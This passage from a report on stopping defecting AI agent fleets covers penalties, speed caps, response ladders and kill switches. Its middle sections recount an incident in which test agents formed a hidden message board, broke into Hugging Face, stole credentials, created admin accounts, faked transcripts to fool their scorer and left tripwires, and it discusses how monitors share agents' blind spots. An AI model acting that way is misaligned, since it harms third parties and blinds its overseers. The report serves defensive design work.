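The purchasing fleet also lacks Ethereum's proof of who broke the rule. On Ethereum, two signatures identify the offending validator, and the number of offenders only determines how much it pays. A high total of order pairs doesn't identify which agents defected, so the company would have to establish each agent's guilt separately before applying a scaled penalty. It should also expel each offender immediately, as Ethereum does, however few there are, because a charge that arrives after 18 days can't stop a defection in progress.

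### Extending the penalty to ordinary failures

Slashing is so rare that it may give operators little everyday reason to diversify. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* therefore proposed a similar penalty for mundane failures, such as missing a vote. At present, an offline validator pays the same whether it fails alone or together with 30% of the network. dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, a draft change to the protocol that they have since revised, would multiply the main penalty for being offline by

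$$\min(1+765x,\;256)$$

where x is the share of stake offline beyond its recent average. An outage of 1% would start at about nine times the normal penalty and one of 10% at about 78 times. The multiplier reaches its cap when a third of the stake is offline, where a harsher existing penalty takes over. A validator that goes down for a day with 10% of the network would lose 3.6 weeks of earnings, compared with about one day's earnings if it failed alone.

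The researchers replayed four real outages to see what validators would have paid, as a multiple of today's penalties.

| Outage | Highest share of stake offline | First draft | Revised version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023, loss of finality | 69% | 1.16 | 79 |
| January 2024, Besu software | 12.4% | 1.04 | 3.4 |
| January 2024, Nethermind software | 18.8% | 1.01 | 14 |
| December 2025, Prysm software | 29.8% | 1.01 | 45 |

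The first draft was meant to punish such events, but it would have changed almost nothing. It compared each outage with a counter that adjusted during the outage, so the total extra penalty for an outage of a given size was fixed. Raising the cap only imposed the same penalty in less time. A purchasing company could make a similar mistake by recalculating its normal number of order pairs from the last few days, because after a week of order splitting the breaker would treat splitting as normal.

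In the revised version, the average takes about six days to move halfway towards a new level, so the multiplier is highest when an outage begins and falls as validators return. In the replay of December 2025, validators that took 24 to 36 hours to recover paid 1.5 times as much as those that took six to eight hours, compared with 4.7 times as much under today's rules. Operators would therefore pay mainly for failing together, and most of the cost would not fall on small operators, who often need longer for repairs.

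Some of the extra penalties would fall on bystanders. Someone whose validator happens to be offline for six hours while 40% of the network is down would lose about three weeks of earnings, because the network has no way to detect why a validator is silent. But operators running an unaffected program would stay online and pay nothing extra. The proposal destroys the extra penalties instead of sharing them among the validators that stayed online, because sharing them would reward anyone able to knock a competitor offline.

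Ethereum's developers have not adopted the idea. EIP-7716 remains a draft, and *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) lists it as declined for the Hegotá upgrade. In the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026), six grades from teams at the foundation averaged 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 4. The teams objected to adding complexity to an upgrade they wanted to keep light, but did not dispute the calculations.

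### Capping speed instead of punishing

Ethereum also limits how fast validators can leave. Without a limit, attackers could withdraw their stake before anyone could slash it. All departing validators join an exit queue, from which the network releases at most 256 ETH every 6.4 minutes. That is about 57,600 ETH a day, or 1,800 validators with 32 ETH each. At that rate, a third of the 40 million ETH would take 231 days to leave.

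Honest validators wait in the same queue, and Kiln reports waits of more than 40 days in 2025. *Adding flexibility to Ethereum's exit queue* points out that long waits also cost the network, because people demand a higher return on money they can't withdraw quickly. *EIP-8061* (D'Amato and Elowsson, 2025) proposes roughly quadrupling the exit limit. The tradeoff, according to the summary in Robust Incentives Group's *EIP-8061*, is that a computer could stay disconnected for only about seven days, half as long as now, before it had to trust someone else to tell it which chain is genuine. Kiln reports that developers settled on a simplified version in May 2026, with a limit of about 1,187 ETH, and were testing it for the upgrade before Hegotá.

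The exit limit seems to weaken the correlation penalty in very large slashings. Slashed validators also join the exit queue, and the Electra code charges the correlation penalty 18 days before a validator may withdraw. If the queue is long enough, the mass slashing has dropped out of the 36-day window by then. By the code's arithmetic, this happens to any validator with more than about 3.1 million ETH ahead of it in the queue. If the network slashed 10% of all stake at once, about the last quarter of the offenders would escape most of the penalty. A limit of 1,187 ETH would confine the problem to slashings of more than a third of all stake. When a design combines a speed cap with a scaled penalty, it is worth checking how the two interact at the largest sizes, where both matter most.

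For a fleet, a speed cap has a great advantage over a penalty, which is that it works whatever the agents want. If all the agents together can take at most C per hour, then

$$L(n)=\min(ng,\,C)\,\bigl(D(n)+R\bigr)\;\le\;C\,\bigl(D(n)+R\bigr)$$

However many agents defect, the loss can't exceed C for each hour until the stop is complete. The cap also changes how loss depends on n. With the earlier figures of g = $100 an hour, D = 40/n hours and a half-hour response, a cap of $5,000 an hour gives these losses:

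| Defectors | Loss without a cap | Loss with a cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| 50 | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| 100 | $9,000 | $4,500 |
| 1,000 | $54,000 | $2,700 |

Total loss peaks at n = C/g, here 50 defectors, and then falls, because additional defectors trigger the alarm sooner without increasing the total taken per hour. Under these assumptions, mass defection limits itself in the strong sense, even if the breaker is good at detecting small groups. The cap gives every kind of theft this property, which the supplier's rebates had only because their flow happened to be limited.

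The cap has to cover the whole fleet, because a limit of €1,000 an hour per agent still lets a thousand agents take €1 million an hour. It also has to be tighter than any other limit on the same process. Lido, a service that stakes ETH for its customers, limits how many validators it asks to exit in one batch. *Capping the number of exit requests in a single VEBO oracle report* explains that this limit still allows about 2,400 requests a day. The network releases only about 1,800 validators a day, so Lido's limit doesn't slow actual exits.

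The purchasing company could cap second orders to the same supplier at 30 an hour. Honest agents place about 20 an hour, so if they act independently, an order has to wait for the next hour on roughly one day in eight. At €1,500 per pair, the company can lose at most €45,000 an hour. If 1,000 agents defect, and it takes about two hours for the alarm to go off and another hour to respond, the maximum loss is about €135,000, compared with €450,000 without the cap.

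This works only if the breaker counts the orders agents request. If it counts completed orders, the cap holds the count to 30 an hour, the alarm takes eight hours instead of two, and the possible loss rises back to about €400,000. Defectors also crowd out honest agents. With 118 requests an hour for 30 places, only about a quarter of honest agents' second orders get through.

### Charging more when more people leave

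Investment funds use swing pricing, a response somewhere between a penalty and a cap. When many investors withdraw on one day, the fund has to sell assets quickly, which costs money. If it paid the leavers full value, those who stay would bear that cost, so the fund lowers the price for everyone who withdraws that day. In a €100 million fund, meeting withdrawals of €2 million might cost 0.2% of the amount sold, and meeting €10 million might cost 1%. Leavers would then receive €99.80 for every €100 of assets in the first case and €99 in the second.

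The charge covers a cost and isn't a penalty, so nobody has to decide whether an investor had a good reason to leave. As with the SEC's fee for money-market funds, investors gain nothing by leaving earlier in the day, but those who expect heavier outflows tomorrow still have a reason to leave today.

A purchasing company could copy this by charging a site's budget a fee when it places a second order. The fee could be, say, €1 for every ten pairs above the usual 200 that day, which comes to €10 on a day with 300 pairs and €98 on a day with 1,180. Honest sites would pay too, but the money would stay inside the company.

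Tomašev and colleagues suggest charges of this kind for markets of AI agents. One is a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, to discourage them from flooding one another with requests. Another is a fee for adding text to a shared database. The fee would be higher for text that mostly repeats existing entries, because repetition makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. The researchers acknowledge that such taxes have risks and that a database fee would have to allow for useful repetition.

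### What the proposals for AI agents offer

Tomašev and colleagues propose a tiered breaker that ranges from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity, along with two further controls. If automated monitoring detected agents acquiring too much computing power, the system could automatically quarantine them and restrict their resources. An emergency mechanism could disable risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves. The researchers would hide the details of the monitoring from the agents to make the system harder to game.

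The case for these breakers rests mainly on an analogy with financial markets. The researchers describe them without giving trigger levels, false-alarm rates or trial results. They call for prototypes, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

An August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute uses tiers in a different sense, sorting deployments by who governs the agents. This largely determines who could operate a breaker. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can stop them all. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and a set of rules, so they would have to agree in advance on who may stop whose agents. Open environments such as the public internet have no central authority, and an organisation can reliably withdraw only its own agents.

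The Australian report draws on published research and consultation with industry. It chooses risks and controls largely on current evidence, but warns that some oversight techniques depend on properties of today's models that may not last. Like the DeepMind proposal, it is more useful for deciding which controls to consider than for estimating how much loss a particular sequence of responses would prevent.

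### A response ladder for the purchasing fleet

The purchasing company has a single governing authority, so it can use every level. Assume that holding an honest order for review costs €10 in delay and staff time and, as before, a false shutdown of the fleet costs €20,000. The breaker counts second orders that agents request from the same supplier and resets to zero each morning. The hourly cap of 30 applies throughout.

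| Trigger | Action | Cost of an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 243 requests | Hold all second orders to the same supplier until a person approves them | About 200 held orders, up to €2,000 |
| 400 requests | Also hold anything that takes an agent past €1,000 a day across all suppliers | Perhaps 500 more held orders, up to €5,000 |
| 1,000 requests | Cancel the fleet's payment credentials | €20,000 |

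The first step blocks ordinary order splitting. If requests keep rising, the cause is probably widespread. The next step covers other routes agents may then try, such as buying half the order from a second supplier. Cancelling the credentials is for a defection so large that the company can no longer assume it understands what the agents are doing.

A group of 100 defectors reaches the first trigger after about 8 hours and never reaches the second. A thousand defectors reach the three triggers after about 2, 3.5 and 8.5 hours. If the whole fleet defects, it reaches them after 15 minutes, 24 minutes and an hour. The cap limits the orders the fleet could split in those first 15 minutes to €45,000, compared with about €365,000 without it.

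The ladder is most useful when honest agents react alike. With the earlier correlation of 0.01, the fleet would pass 243 by chance about every third day and 400 about once in 13 days, but hardly ever 1,000. A fixed breaker that shut everything down at 243 would cost about €7,600 a day on average in false alarms, while the ladder would cost at most about €1,150. Raising the fixed limit to 620 would avoid most false alarms, but 200 agents could then split orders for weeks without tripping it. A cheap first response lets the company act on weak evidence. The earlier formula for the best false-alarm interval implies that a response that costs a tenth as much should go off ten times as often.

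The ladder could fail in two ways. First, agents may repeat a held request. In Anthropic's queue test, agents sent millions of requests for about a hundred jobs. If the breaker counts every attempt, a few agents that keep retrying could push it to the top step, so it should count each purchase once. Second, held orders could overwhelm the approvers. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene, and a tired approver with a thousand requests may accept them all. Orders that nobody has reviewed should therefore stay on hold.

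If the response increases in fixed steps, a patient group could stay just below a trigger. Ethereum's formula avoids this by raising the penalty slightly with each additional offender. The company could do the same by lengthening the hold on second orders by a minute for every request above 200. A gradual rule also gives agents less reason to hurry before a trigger.

### When a penalty deters an agent, and who pays

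Ethereum's penalties work because each validator's owner cares about losing the stake, chooses the software and looks after the keys. The validator itself is a program with no concern for its stake. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, which would tie each agent's identity to a legally identifiable owner and pay a forfeited bond to an insurance pool or the harmed party.

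A penalty, like a halt, influences an agent only if the agent knows about it and would lose something it pursues. Taking €1,000 from the company's bond doesn't matter to an agent trying to get parts on time. The fee on second orders might matter, because it leaves the agent's site with less money for parts. But the agent has to predict the fee, which depends on what thousands of other agents do that day. A copy of the same model might reason that the others will probably decide as it does, and so expect a high fee. Whether current agents reason this way when they're about to break a rule is an empirical question, and a company shouldn't risk its budget by assuming that they do.

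A penalty that grows with n can also be too small to deter a lone defector. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 agents, a lone defector gains $4,050 before the breaker stops it, while each of a thousand gains only $54. If the chance of being caught is 50%, deterring the lone agent requires an expected forfeit of $8,100 when it is caught. Under Ethereum's formula it would forfeit only 0.3% of its bond, so the bond would have to be $2.7 million. If all thousand defected, each would forfeit its whole bond, so a bond of $108 per agent would be enough. Ethereum can use small penalties for isolated offenders because a lone validator can do little harm by contradicting itself. A purchasing agent can do real harm alone, so its penalty should also include a substantial amount that doesn't depend on n.

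Whoever pays for defections also has a reason to hide evidence of them. On Ethereum, the contradictory messages are public, and a validator earns a reward for including the proof in a block. The purchasing company, however, keeps its own log. If a regulator or insurer charged it by the number of defectors, the company could save the most by under-reporting the largest defections. The regulator or insurer would need a separate copy of the purchase log that the company couldn't edit.

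## Getting from the alarm to a completed stop

Holding an order or cancelling a payment credential takes effect only some time after the alarm, and the agents keep spending until then. When the group of defectors is large, most of the loss occurs during this response time, which has five stages. First, the alert reaches a person or program able to act on it. Triage then establishes whether the alarm is real and which agents it concerns. Next, someone with authority decides what to stop, and staff or software carry out the decision. The last stage is confirming that nothing is still running, which counts as response time because an agent missed by the first attempt keeps working until a check finds it.

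Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents are splitting orders, each taking €150 an hour, and the company has no cap on orders. Every minute then costs €2,500. An hour's response might divide up like this:

| Stage | What lengthens it | Minutes | Unapproved spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Messages that nobody treats as urgent, nights, weekends | 10 | €25,000 |
| Triage | Honest activity that looks similar, too many records to read | 30 | €75,000 |
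| Decision | Unclear authority, fear of disrupting other work | 15 | €37,500 |
| Execution | Agents and credentials in many places | 5 | €12,500 |
| Confirmation | Incomplete lists of agents, unreliable logs | Varies | Whatever the missed agents take |

If the first attempt stops a share s of the defectors after R₁ hours, and finding the others takes another R₂ hours, the loss after the alarm is

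$$n\,g\,\bigl[R_1+(1-s)R_2\bigr]$$

With s = 95% and R₂ = 10 hours, the 50 missed agents take another €75,000, half as much as the whole group took in the first hour.

Execution can also take longer as the group grows. If one employee shuts down agents one at a time, taking a minute for each, the agents at the end of the queue keep spending while they wait. With τ as the time per agent, the group takes about gτn²/2 during execution. That is €12,500 for 100 defectors and €1.25 million for 1,000, so ten times as many defectors take a hundred times as much. Cancelling a payment credential that the whole fleet shares avoids the queue.

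### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the group grew. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and found that over 50 agents were using an unsanctioned message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how to fool the test's automatic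 scorer. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had several warnings before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a shared server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

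The agents then sent so much traffic to that server that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, and the stop took place in stages over the following ten days.

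| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 19 July, 17:34 | Agents solve a test task |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |
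| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and blocks the test from running |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work on the main model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff shut down one more, little-used version that they had since found |

### Why 700 attackers didn't set off an alarm

OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening. The attack ended after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems, nearly eight days after an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers.

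The evidence was plentiful. The part of the server that held the message board contained about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it. METR estimates that over 90% of the entries that weren't messages came from agents cheating on cyber tasks. The number of new entries per hour would probably have stood out, but OpenAI doesn't report that anyone was tracking it. The rule that delay falls as c/n assumes that a breaker is already adding up the evidence.

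The group's size helped raise an alarm once, when its traffic brought down the server on 4 July. The alarm failed at triage because responders dealt with a compromised server, while the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the communication between agents was. A large group can be noticed and still continue if the people who notice it misjudge what they have found.

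This is one incident, with no smaller attack to compare it with and no breaker designed to count defectors, so we can't tell from it how well such a breaker would have worked. It does count against the idea that an attack will be stopped early just because it is large.

OpenAI also wasn't running chain-of-thought monitoring on these evaluations. This kind of monitoring checks the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI had used it mainly on internal coding work. It might have caught the attack, because the agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and trying to fool the scorer.

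OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has tested this claim, and METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. OpenAI also improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened, which makes the same incident easier to catch. A page also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the run, since the responders on 27 June already knew about a message board and let the run continue.

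### OpenAI's half-hour rules and Knight's 45 minutes

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Paged staff may also end the experiments themselves.

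Under the second rule, staff who are unsure must pause the agents, whereas in June they could leave them running. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come by 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. Responders actually took five and a half hours to reach the first runs.

Paging staff around the clock may also matter. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, although its report doesn't say whether this slowed the response.

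An hour is still too long for some failures. Knight Capital's trading error of August 2012 lasted about 45 minutes and cost roughly $10 million a minute, so a 30-minute review alone would have cost about $300 million. If staff had used the full hour, the error would have ended before any pause.

The SEC's order on Knight describes failures at several stages. Staff ignored the 97 warning emails, which began at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight also had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. While the router kept sending orders, technicians searched for the cause and removed new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which spread the error to those servers. Knight would have done better to disconnect the router before looking for the cause.

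An operator can work out how long a response it can afford. If B is the most it is willing to lose after the alarm, then

$$R\le\frac{B}{ng}$$

For B = €25,000, the purchasing company has ten minutes to stop 1,000 defectors and one minute to stop 10,000. In one minute, a person can hardly read the alert, let alone decide whether to believe it.

### What a kill switch has to cover

Stopping the running agents may not be enough, because an agent can leave behind things that work without it. METR describes agents that set up automatic tripwires to send information to the message board after their runs had ended. On 19 July, other agents found key material and code left from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Responders then had to end six groups of programs that agents had started, remove 22 administrator accounts, and disable 311 sections of the server that agents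 had used for messages.

The switch next has to revoke the agents' credentials, because ending a purchasing agent's program doesn't cancel a payment token that it has copied into a shared file, where another agent can find it. The switch also has to revoke the agent's ability to issue new tokens. Finally, it must block relaunch, because if the company's scheduler starts new agents every morning, stopping today's agents works only until tomorrow.

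Copies of the model running elsewhere are the easiest to overlook. A site manager may have a second agent running under a different account, or a supplier may run the same model for its own sales. OpenAI controlled its research systems and still found another version of the model on 29 July, nine days after it began containing the incident. Its report doesn't say that this version did any harm.

Short-lived credentials cut off even copies that nobody has found. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends them so that agents don't run "in perpetuity". Suppose the purchasing agents' credentials last an hour, expire at evenly spread times and need central approval to renew. If the company stops renewing them, every agent loses access within an hour, and after half an hour on average. A thousand defectors could take about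 €75,000 after renewals stop, or €12,500 if the credentials last ten minutes. This method fails if agents can issue credentials to themselves. During the July incident, agents obtained tokens valid for a year.

Several companies now sell parts of such a switch. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a product that the security company CrowdStrike launched in November 2026. It lets security staff end an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut its access to the company network, but a copy on someone else's network could keep running. In September, Nvidia launched Sentry, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection that monitors agents and quarantines those that leave their boundaries. Neither article gives measured stopping times or false-alarm rates.

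Such tools mainly shorten execution. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. When many agents defect, identifying them can take far longer than raising the alarm, as the earlier calculation for a hundred agents showed.

An operator that divides its agents into smaller groups in advance may not have to stop the whole fleet. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advises firms to list all their agents, give each agent workload an identity and divide the agents into groups whose access they can revoke separately. A company with purchasing agents could then freeze only those that buy from one supplier, or those that have read one shared file. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by type of agent, type of work or test.

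### Monitors that share the agents' weaknesses

People can't read the logs of a thousand agents in half an hour, so triage will often depend on a language model monitor. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents, it may accept their excuses.

METR encountered this risk in its own investigation. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The analysing agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysing agent to review the case, and that agent suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the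 message board had approved the change.

METR saw no specific sign that the model was lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed. It also found many ordinary mistakes, such as missing data and invented differences between datasets, so the lenient summaries may have come from poor judgement about difficult material. METR doesn't report how a different model would have done.

Adding a second monitor helps less if it misses the same things. If each monitor misses a defection with probability m, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability

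$$m^2+r\,m(1-m)$$

With m = 10%, two independent monitors both fail 1% of the time. With r = 0.5 they both fail 5.5% of the time.

A shared blind spot also removes the advantage of having more defectors to catch. If a monitor has a 10% chance of missing each defector independently, the chance that it misses all of ten is one in ten billion. But if there is a 10% chance that the agents all defect in a way the monitor never recognises, the chance that it misses all of them is 10%, whether there are ten or a thousand.

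A monitor from another company may help, though it could share the blind spot. For the purchasing fleet, a simple count of split requests is a better addition, because an agent's reasons for splitting them can't change the count. The language model can look for other forms of defection and help explain alarms that the count triggers.

### Keeping the logs out of the agents' reach

Every stage after the alert depends on records, and agents may have reasons to change them. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the cases METR found were small, easily spotted tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. More skilful alterations would have been harder to find.

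OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors read, but METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. It is unclear how to reconcile the two findings, though OpenAI's monitors may read a different record from the transcripts METR received.

Monitoring tools need protection as well. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the tool that had raised the alert less than three hours earlier. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them. An intruder who used such credentials could try to silence the alarm during the response.

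The purchasing company should therefore have its payment system write the log and send a copy to storage that no agent can reach. Suppliers' invoices give it a second record. During confirmation, a log with no new orders could mean that the agents have stopped ordering or that the log has stopped recording. Staff can tell the difference by placing a marked test order, which should appear in the log. They can also try a few of the agents' old credentials, which should fail.

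### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends testing the shutdown process before agents get access to any system. In a stand-down drill, an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer use its tools. The agent's reply doesn't count as proof, since an agent can acknowledge the order and still have a working payment account.

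The article also recommends testing agents as a team and cites the July incident as an example of what individual tests can miss. In the purchasing fleet, one agent might hand its unfinished order to another as it shuts down, and the shutdown would count as a success in a drill that tested only that agent.

Timing each stage separately shows where the delay is. If triage takes forty minutes and execution takes two, a faster kill switch won't help much. Some drills should take place at a weekend or when the usual decision-maker is away. The longest time any agent takes to stop matters as well as the average, because a few agents can keep running for hours.

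One successful drill is limited evidence that the switch will stop the whole fleet. Even if agents failed independently, a drill in which all 300 stopped would let the operator be 95% confident only that no more than about 1% would fail to stop, which could be 100 agents in a fleet of 10,000. Agents on one model and one platform don't fail independently, because a software update could disable the switch for all of them. For that kind of failure, the whole drill is a single observation, and after ten successful drills the operator can be 95% confident only that the switch fails less than about 26% of the time. This is a reason to repeat drills after each change of model or software, and to have a second way of stopping the fleet that doesn't depend on the first.

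### When to stop without asking

A person reviewing the alarm may know something the breaker doesn't, such as that a supplier has stopped selling large boxes. The review also takes time. Suppose it takes h hours and always recognises a false alarm. If the alarm is real with probability p and a false halt costs C, stopping automatically has the lower expected cost when

$$p>\frac{C}{C+n\,g\,h}$$

With a false halt at €20,000, €150 an hour per agent and an hour's review, the thresholds are:

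| Defectors if the alarm is real | Stop automatically if the alarm is more likely to be real than |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% |

This favours requiring a person's approval to stop after a small alarm and stopping automatically after a large one. But the operator must estimate n from the same count that raised the alarm, and a shared honest reaction can inflate that count. It is therefore better to base an automatic stop on the count of split requests than on the count of order pairs.

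Reviewers also dismiss real alarms, as the on-call staff did in June. If they dismiss one in ten, and the agents then continue for ten hours each time, the average delay rises from one hour to 1.9 hours, and the threshold for 100 defectors falls from 57% to 41%.

Stopping automatically has drawbacks beyond idle agents. IT Brew points out that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that depend on the model. It also raises the question of who should trigger the shutdown when a company uses an agent built into another firm's software. The purchasing company may want to freeze one supplier's orders, while the model's developer can cut off every customer at once. They should agree in advance which of them acts and when, or they may have to settle it by phone during the decision stage.

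For most fleets, a sensible compromise is to pause automatically and have a person approve the restart. The automatic action should be easy to reverse, such as holding orders or refusing to renew credentials. Deleting agents or their files can wait. OpenAI's rule keeps people in charge for the first half-hour, then makes a pause the default. The company is also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page promptly. SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged a need for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures".

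### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make some of these preparations compulsory. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require covered companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

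When writing these rules, the department would have to consider a graded response matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk. The bill lists slowing a system down, disabling a capability, suspending or shutting down the whole system, and switching to a backup or an earlier version. It doesn't mention the number of defecting agents, although the department could treat that as part of severity.

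If the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order a company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and monitoring records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical records. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

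The bill sets no maximum response time. A company would have to carry out its duties under an order "as soon as practicable", and the department would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. An order might help with an incident that lasts for days, but it would be far too slow for one like Knight's. The bill would work mainly by making companies build and maintain their own controls.

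The bill's coverage is also narrow. It applies only to systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, and the company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The purchasing company wouldn't qualify, though the developer of its model might. A covered incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July breach began in such a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The agents arguably left the test when they entered Hugging Face's systems, but the bill doesn't settle whether the breach would then be covered.

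The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, might come closer to covering such a case. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would leave developers in control of the switch. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that on 16 September he asked for unanimous consent to speed up the bill, and Rand Paul objected. Paul worried that such a broad requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for prescription analysis. A requirement focused on what an agent can do, such as spend money or change other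 people's systems, would partly meet that objection.

As of 26 November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended in early January, or he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, and Lieu will be part of the House leadership. AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, which Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary and largely concerned with measures such as internal and external safety audits.

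## Designing and testing for staggered defection

Defection spread over time can stay below any trigger based on only one hour or one day of data, so even a fast kill switch may never activate. In the earlier example, 1,000 purchasing agents split one order each, ten a day, and the daily count never came near its limit. If the company had also kept a 32-day total from the same log, that total would have reached 320 split orders by day 32, just over four standard deviations above normal. A trigger at that level would have stopped the agents at roughly €480,000 of unapproved spending instead of €1.5 million.

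### Short and long windows

Suppose the company now runs its 10,000 agents around the clock and counts several kinds of anomaly besides order pairs. Honest agents produce an average of 40 anomalies an hour, independently of one another, so the standard deviation of the hourly count is √40, or about 6.3. If the alarm sounds at four standard deviations above average, chance alone will set it off about once every 13 months. But defecting agents could add about 25 anomalies an hour without setting it off. Because the count resets each hour, about 18,000 defections could go undetected in 30 days.

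Now the company adds a second trigger on the total number of anomalies in the last 30 days. Honest agents produce 28,800 in that time, with a standard deviation of 170. Four standard deviations is 680, or less than one defection an hour over the 30 days.

In general, if honest agents produce b anomalies an hour, they produce bt in a window of t hours. Independent counts of this kind have a variance equal to their average, so an alarm set z standard deviations above average leaves room for

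$$H(t)=z\sqrt{bt}$$

The room grows with the square root of the window's length, so twice as many defections can go undetected in a window four times as long. If the operator checks only short windows of w hours, the room over a period t is (t/w) × z√(bw), which grows in proportion to t.

| Window | Honest anomalies | Room for defection | Room per hour | Room as a share of honest anomalies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
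| 1 hour | 40 | 25 | 25 | 63% |
| 1 day | 960 | 124 | 5.2 | 13% |
| 30 days | 28,800 | 680 | 0.94 | 2.4% |
| 1 year | 350,400 | 2,370 | 0.27 | 0.7% |

The figure of 18,000 understates how strict the hourly trigger is. Twenty-five extra anomalies an hour would raise the average count to the limit, so ordinary variation would set off the alarm within about two hours. A group that defects a steady 3.6 times an hour has an even chance of getting through 30 days without an hourly alarm, and would by then have defected about 2,600 times. The comparable figure for the 30-day trigger is 680, so the longer window is still about four times as strict.

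If the company updates the 30-day total every hour, this trigger would also produce a false alarm less than once in a century. The company could lower the limit to three standard deviations, which would allow about 510 defections before the trigger goes off, and still expect a false alarm only once in six or seven years.

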